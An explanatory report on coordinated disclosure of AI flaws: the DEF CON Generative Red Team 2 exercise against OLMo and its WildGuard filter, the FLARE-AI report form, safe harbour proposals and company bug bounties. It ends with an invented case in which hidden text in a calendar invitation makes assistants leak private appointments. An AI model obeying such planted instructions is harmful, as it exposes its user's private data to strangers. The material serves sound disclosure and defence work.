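Generative Red Team 2 was a two-day practical test of coordinated flaw disclosure at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. The researchers Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee had proposed this approach earlier that year, adapting it from the disclosure process used for software.

The targets were OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its safety filter, WildGuard. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

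Participants worked from a model card for OLMo, a document describing what the model was for and how well it performed. The organisers deliberately overstated the model's suitability, claiming it covered all common uses. A successful report had to identify an important problem, support it with evidence and show that it contradicted the card. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts.

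Most participants came from computer security, where one working attack is usually enough to prove a vulnerability. The judges wanted evidence of a pattern, and rejected most reports at the first stage. The judges then began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure, to keep people interested. Participants produced so many individual jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

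One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the later change. He kept talking to the judges, learned to demonstrate broader failures and won $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The Allen Institute responded by changing the model card to rule out legal advice as a use. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, since the model could still answer legal questions and many users never read a model card. If companies can resolve a report by narrowing a product's stated uses, they need to record separately whether its behaviour has changed.

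The judges also discovered a mistake in the set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this connection between the two programs, but it affected many of their reports. A report therefore has to identify the whole product, including its filters, not just the model.

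The exercise did not test independent judging. The FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues describes the panel as independent, but its members came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions, but the developer's representatives made the final decision. A company could settle disputes more credibly by letting finders appeal to someone with no stake in the model.

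It would also need plenty of staff. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to reviewing a small scientific paper, and much of the work was explaining to people in person what their reports lacked. They suggest that a company unable to judge reports about a particular use, such as medical advice, should consider prohibiting that use.

### A common form for reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed making this kind of reporting permanent. It called for standard flaw reports with rules for testers, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a shared system for alerting everyone affected. FLARE-AI, which appeared in 2026, provides a standard report form and a way to send it to several organisations at once.

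The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

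A FLARE-AI report has only six required fields, but a finder can fill in up to 30. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, the people affected, the policy it may violate, supporting files and plans for publication. The finder can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

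Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They wanted it to be short, while the companies receiving reports wanted more detail, so most questions are optional or appear only when relevant. The team also added an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model, and separated harm to individuals from harm to society.

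The consultation improved the form, but the team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. A structured form can also contain muddled information. The paper's sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but the detailed results in its description come from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Researchers who report flaws through a form can still be sued or banned. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either to researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules. Companies commonly offer one to people looking for conventional security holes, and the 2024 proposal would extend it to people testing for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or dangerous instructions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

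The proposal has a legal half and a technical half. Under the legal promise, the company would:

- treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking
- make no claim that the researcher broke copyright law by getting round technical protections
- waive terms of service that would otherwise prohibit the research
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues

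Under the technical promise, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, explain how to appeal against a suspension, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the findings might be bad for business.

For their part, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across private information, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

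The most important condition is that the company can't be the only judge of whether researchers acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, so researchers depended on the goodwill of the company they might embarrass. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. Companies unwilling to share that power could instead offer suspended researchers an independent appeal.

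A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is illegal even for research. Longpre and colleagues want governments to deal with those cases through legislation or published prosecution policies.

### What protects testers in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of serious misuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers dangers from AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and threats to the integrity of accounts and the platform, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI may transfer reports between its safety and security teams, so a report sent to the wrong programme can still reach the right team, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty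 Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

The bounty still excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily searchable information, Infosecurity Magazine reports. OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for some dangers, including biological ones. A finding that ChatGPT gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group wouldn't obviously fit any of the three public categories, though it could matter more to patients than a leaked trade secret.

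The table adds what is known about other companies. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) is the main source for the legal promises, so a tester should check the current terms before relying on them.

| Company | Ways to report safety flaws | Legal protection as of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public safety bounty since March 2026, plus private campaigns | Covers research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, academic safety research |
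| Anthropic | Invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields | Some protection beyond security research, with unclear limits |
| Google | AI bounty for security and privacy attacks; a separate channel for harmful content | Security research only |
| Meta | Security bounty | Security research only, with Meta as sole judge of good faith |
| Cohere | Allows stress testing and adversarial attacks if the tester discloses flaws responsibly | No explicit legal promise |

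Companies that want to promise testers more can adopt standard terms instead of writing their own. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. It protects testers only at companies that adopt it.

American law mostly protects security research. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. A later administration could change that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. Copyright law also has an exemption for security research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the 2024 workshop that the law should also explicitly cover research into bias, discrimination and harmful outputs.

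New state laws may not protect security researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on frontier AI and found that they regulate developers and contain no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. The European Union already requires protections for independent research on social media platforms. Klyman and colleagues cite this as a precedent and want governments to require AI safe harbours if companies won't offer them voluntarily.

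#### Why companies hesitate

The hardest practical problem is telling researchers from attackers, since both may type the same prompt. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour would protect only people who could later show that they had followed the rules. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account bans, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide immediately whether to cut off access. Advance approval would help university researchers, but someone who finds a flaw by chance needs a quick way to appeal.

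A company may also worry that someone who finds a flaw will publish an attack before the company has fixed it, or demand money to keep quiet. HackerOne doesn't count extortion as good-faith security research, and it advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. After the 2026 testing accidents, a company could reasonably limit its promise to tests that use the finder's own accounts and can't reach outsiders.

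Some worries are more about the company's own interests. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. Under a broad safe harbour, a company might have to give up that argument against anyone who had followed its rules. This explains companies' reluctance, but it is a poor reason to deny protection to everyone else. A cautious company could start by letting an outside reviewer settle disputes over whether a researcher acted in good faith. This would be a small concession if such disputes are as rare as the company hopes.

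### One report from start to finish

In this invented example, a stranger sends a graduate student a meeting invitation containing a hidden request for details of her other appointments. She notices that her AI assistant has replied with those details.

One leak might be a fluke, so she opens two new accounts and fills them with fake appointments. She writes six versions of the invitation and sends each one ten times. The assistant, made by Company A, leaks appointments in 21 of the 60 attempts. It leaks none after 60 ordinary invitations. She repeats the test on Company B's assistant, which leaks in 6 of 60 attempts, and on a small firm's scheduling app that uses Company A's model, which leaks in 18 of 60.

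Her report, with fields similar to FLARE-AI's, reads as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Vulnerability: no known harm, but someone with bad intentions could use it |
| Affected systems | Both assistants and the scheduling app, with versions, dates and how she reached them |
| Description | Hidden text in an invitation can make the assistant reveal private appointments |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant shares appointments only when its user asks it to |
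| Evidence | 21 of 60, 6 of 60 and 18 of 60 attempts, with complete logs |
| Steps to reproduce | The six invitations, account settings and order of events |
| Likely harm | Loss of privacy, and possibly stalking or burglary |
| Publication | Nothing public yet; she plans to publish after 90 days |
| Contact | Her email address |

She sends the report to all three companies and a coordination centre. Company A replies within two days. Company B's web form classifies the report as a content complaint, and nobody answers. The centre contacts Company B's security team directly, and the team reproduces the leak. The centre also asks three other developers to try the invitations, and one of them finds the same weakness in its own assistant.

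Company A adds a filter for hidden text. The original six invitations stop working, but six new ones still succeed in 4 of 60 attempts. The company then makes the assistant ask its user before sending appointments to anyone. The student tries all 12 invitations ten times each, and every attempt fails. The attack could still work occasionally, so Company A keeps monitoring for leaks.

The repair doesn't protect the scheduling app, because the confirmation step is part of Company A's assistant, not the model. The small firm has to build its own confirmation step, and it might never have known to do so if the student had told only Company A.

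Company B asks for two extra weeks. The others agree because nobody has seen a real attack, and the centre publishes a shared notice on day 104. It lists the affected products and the repaired versions, gives the attack's success rates before and after the repairs, and advises other businesses to require confirmation before an assistant shares a calendar. The notice credits the student but omits the wording of the invitations. The centre gives the wording privately to developers, who add it to the tests they run before releasing each new model.
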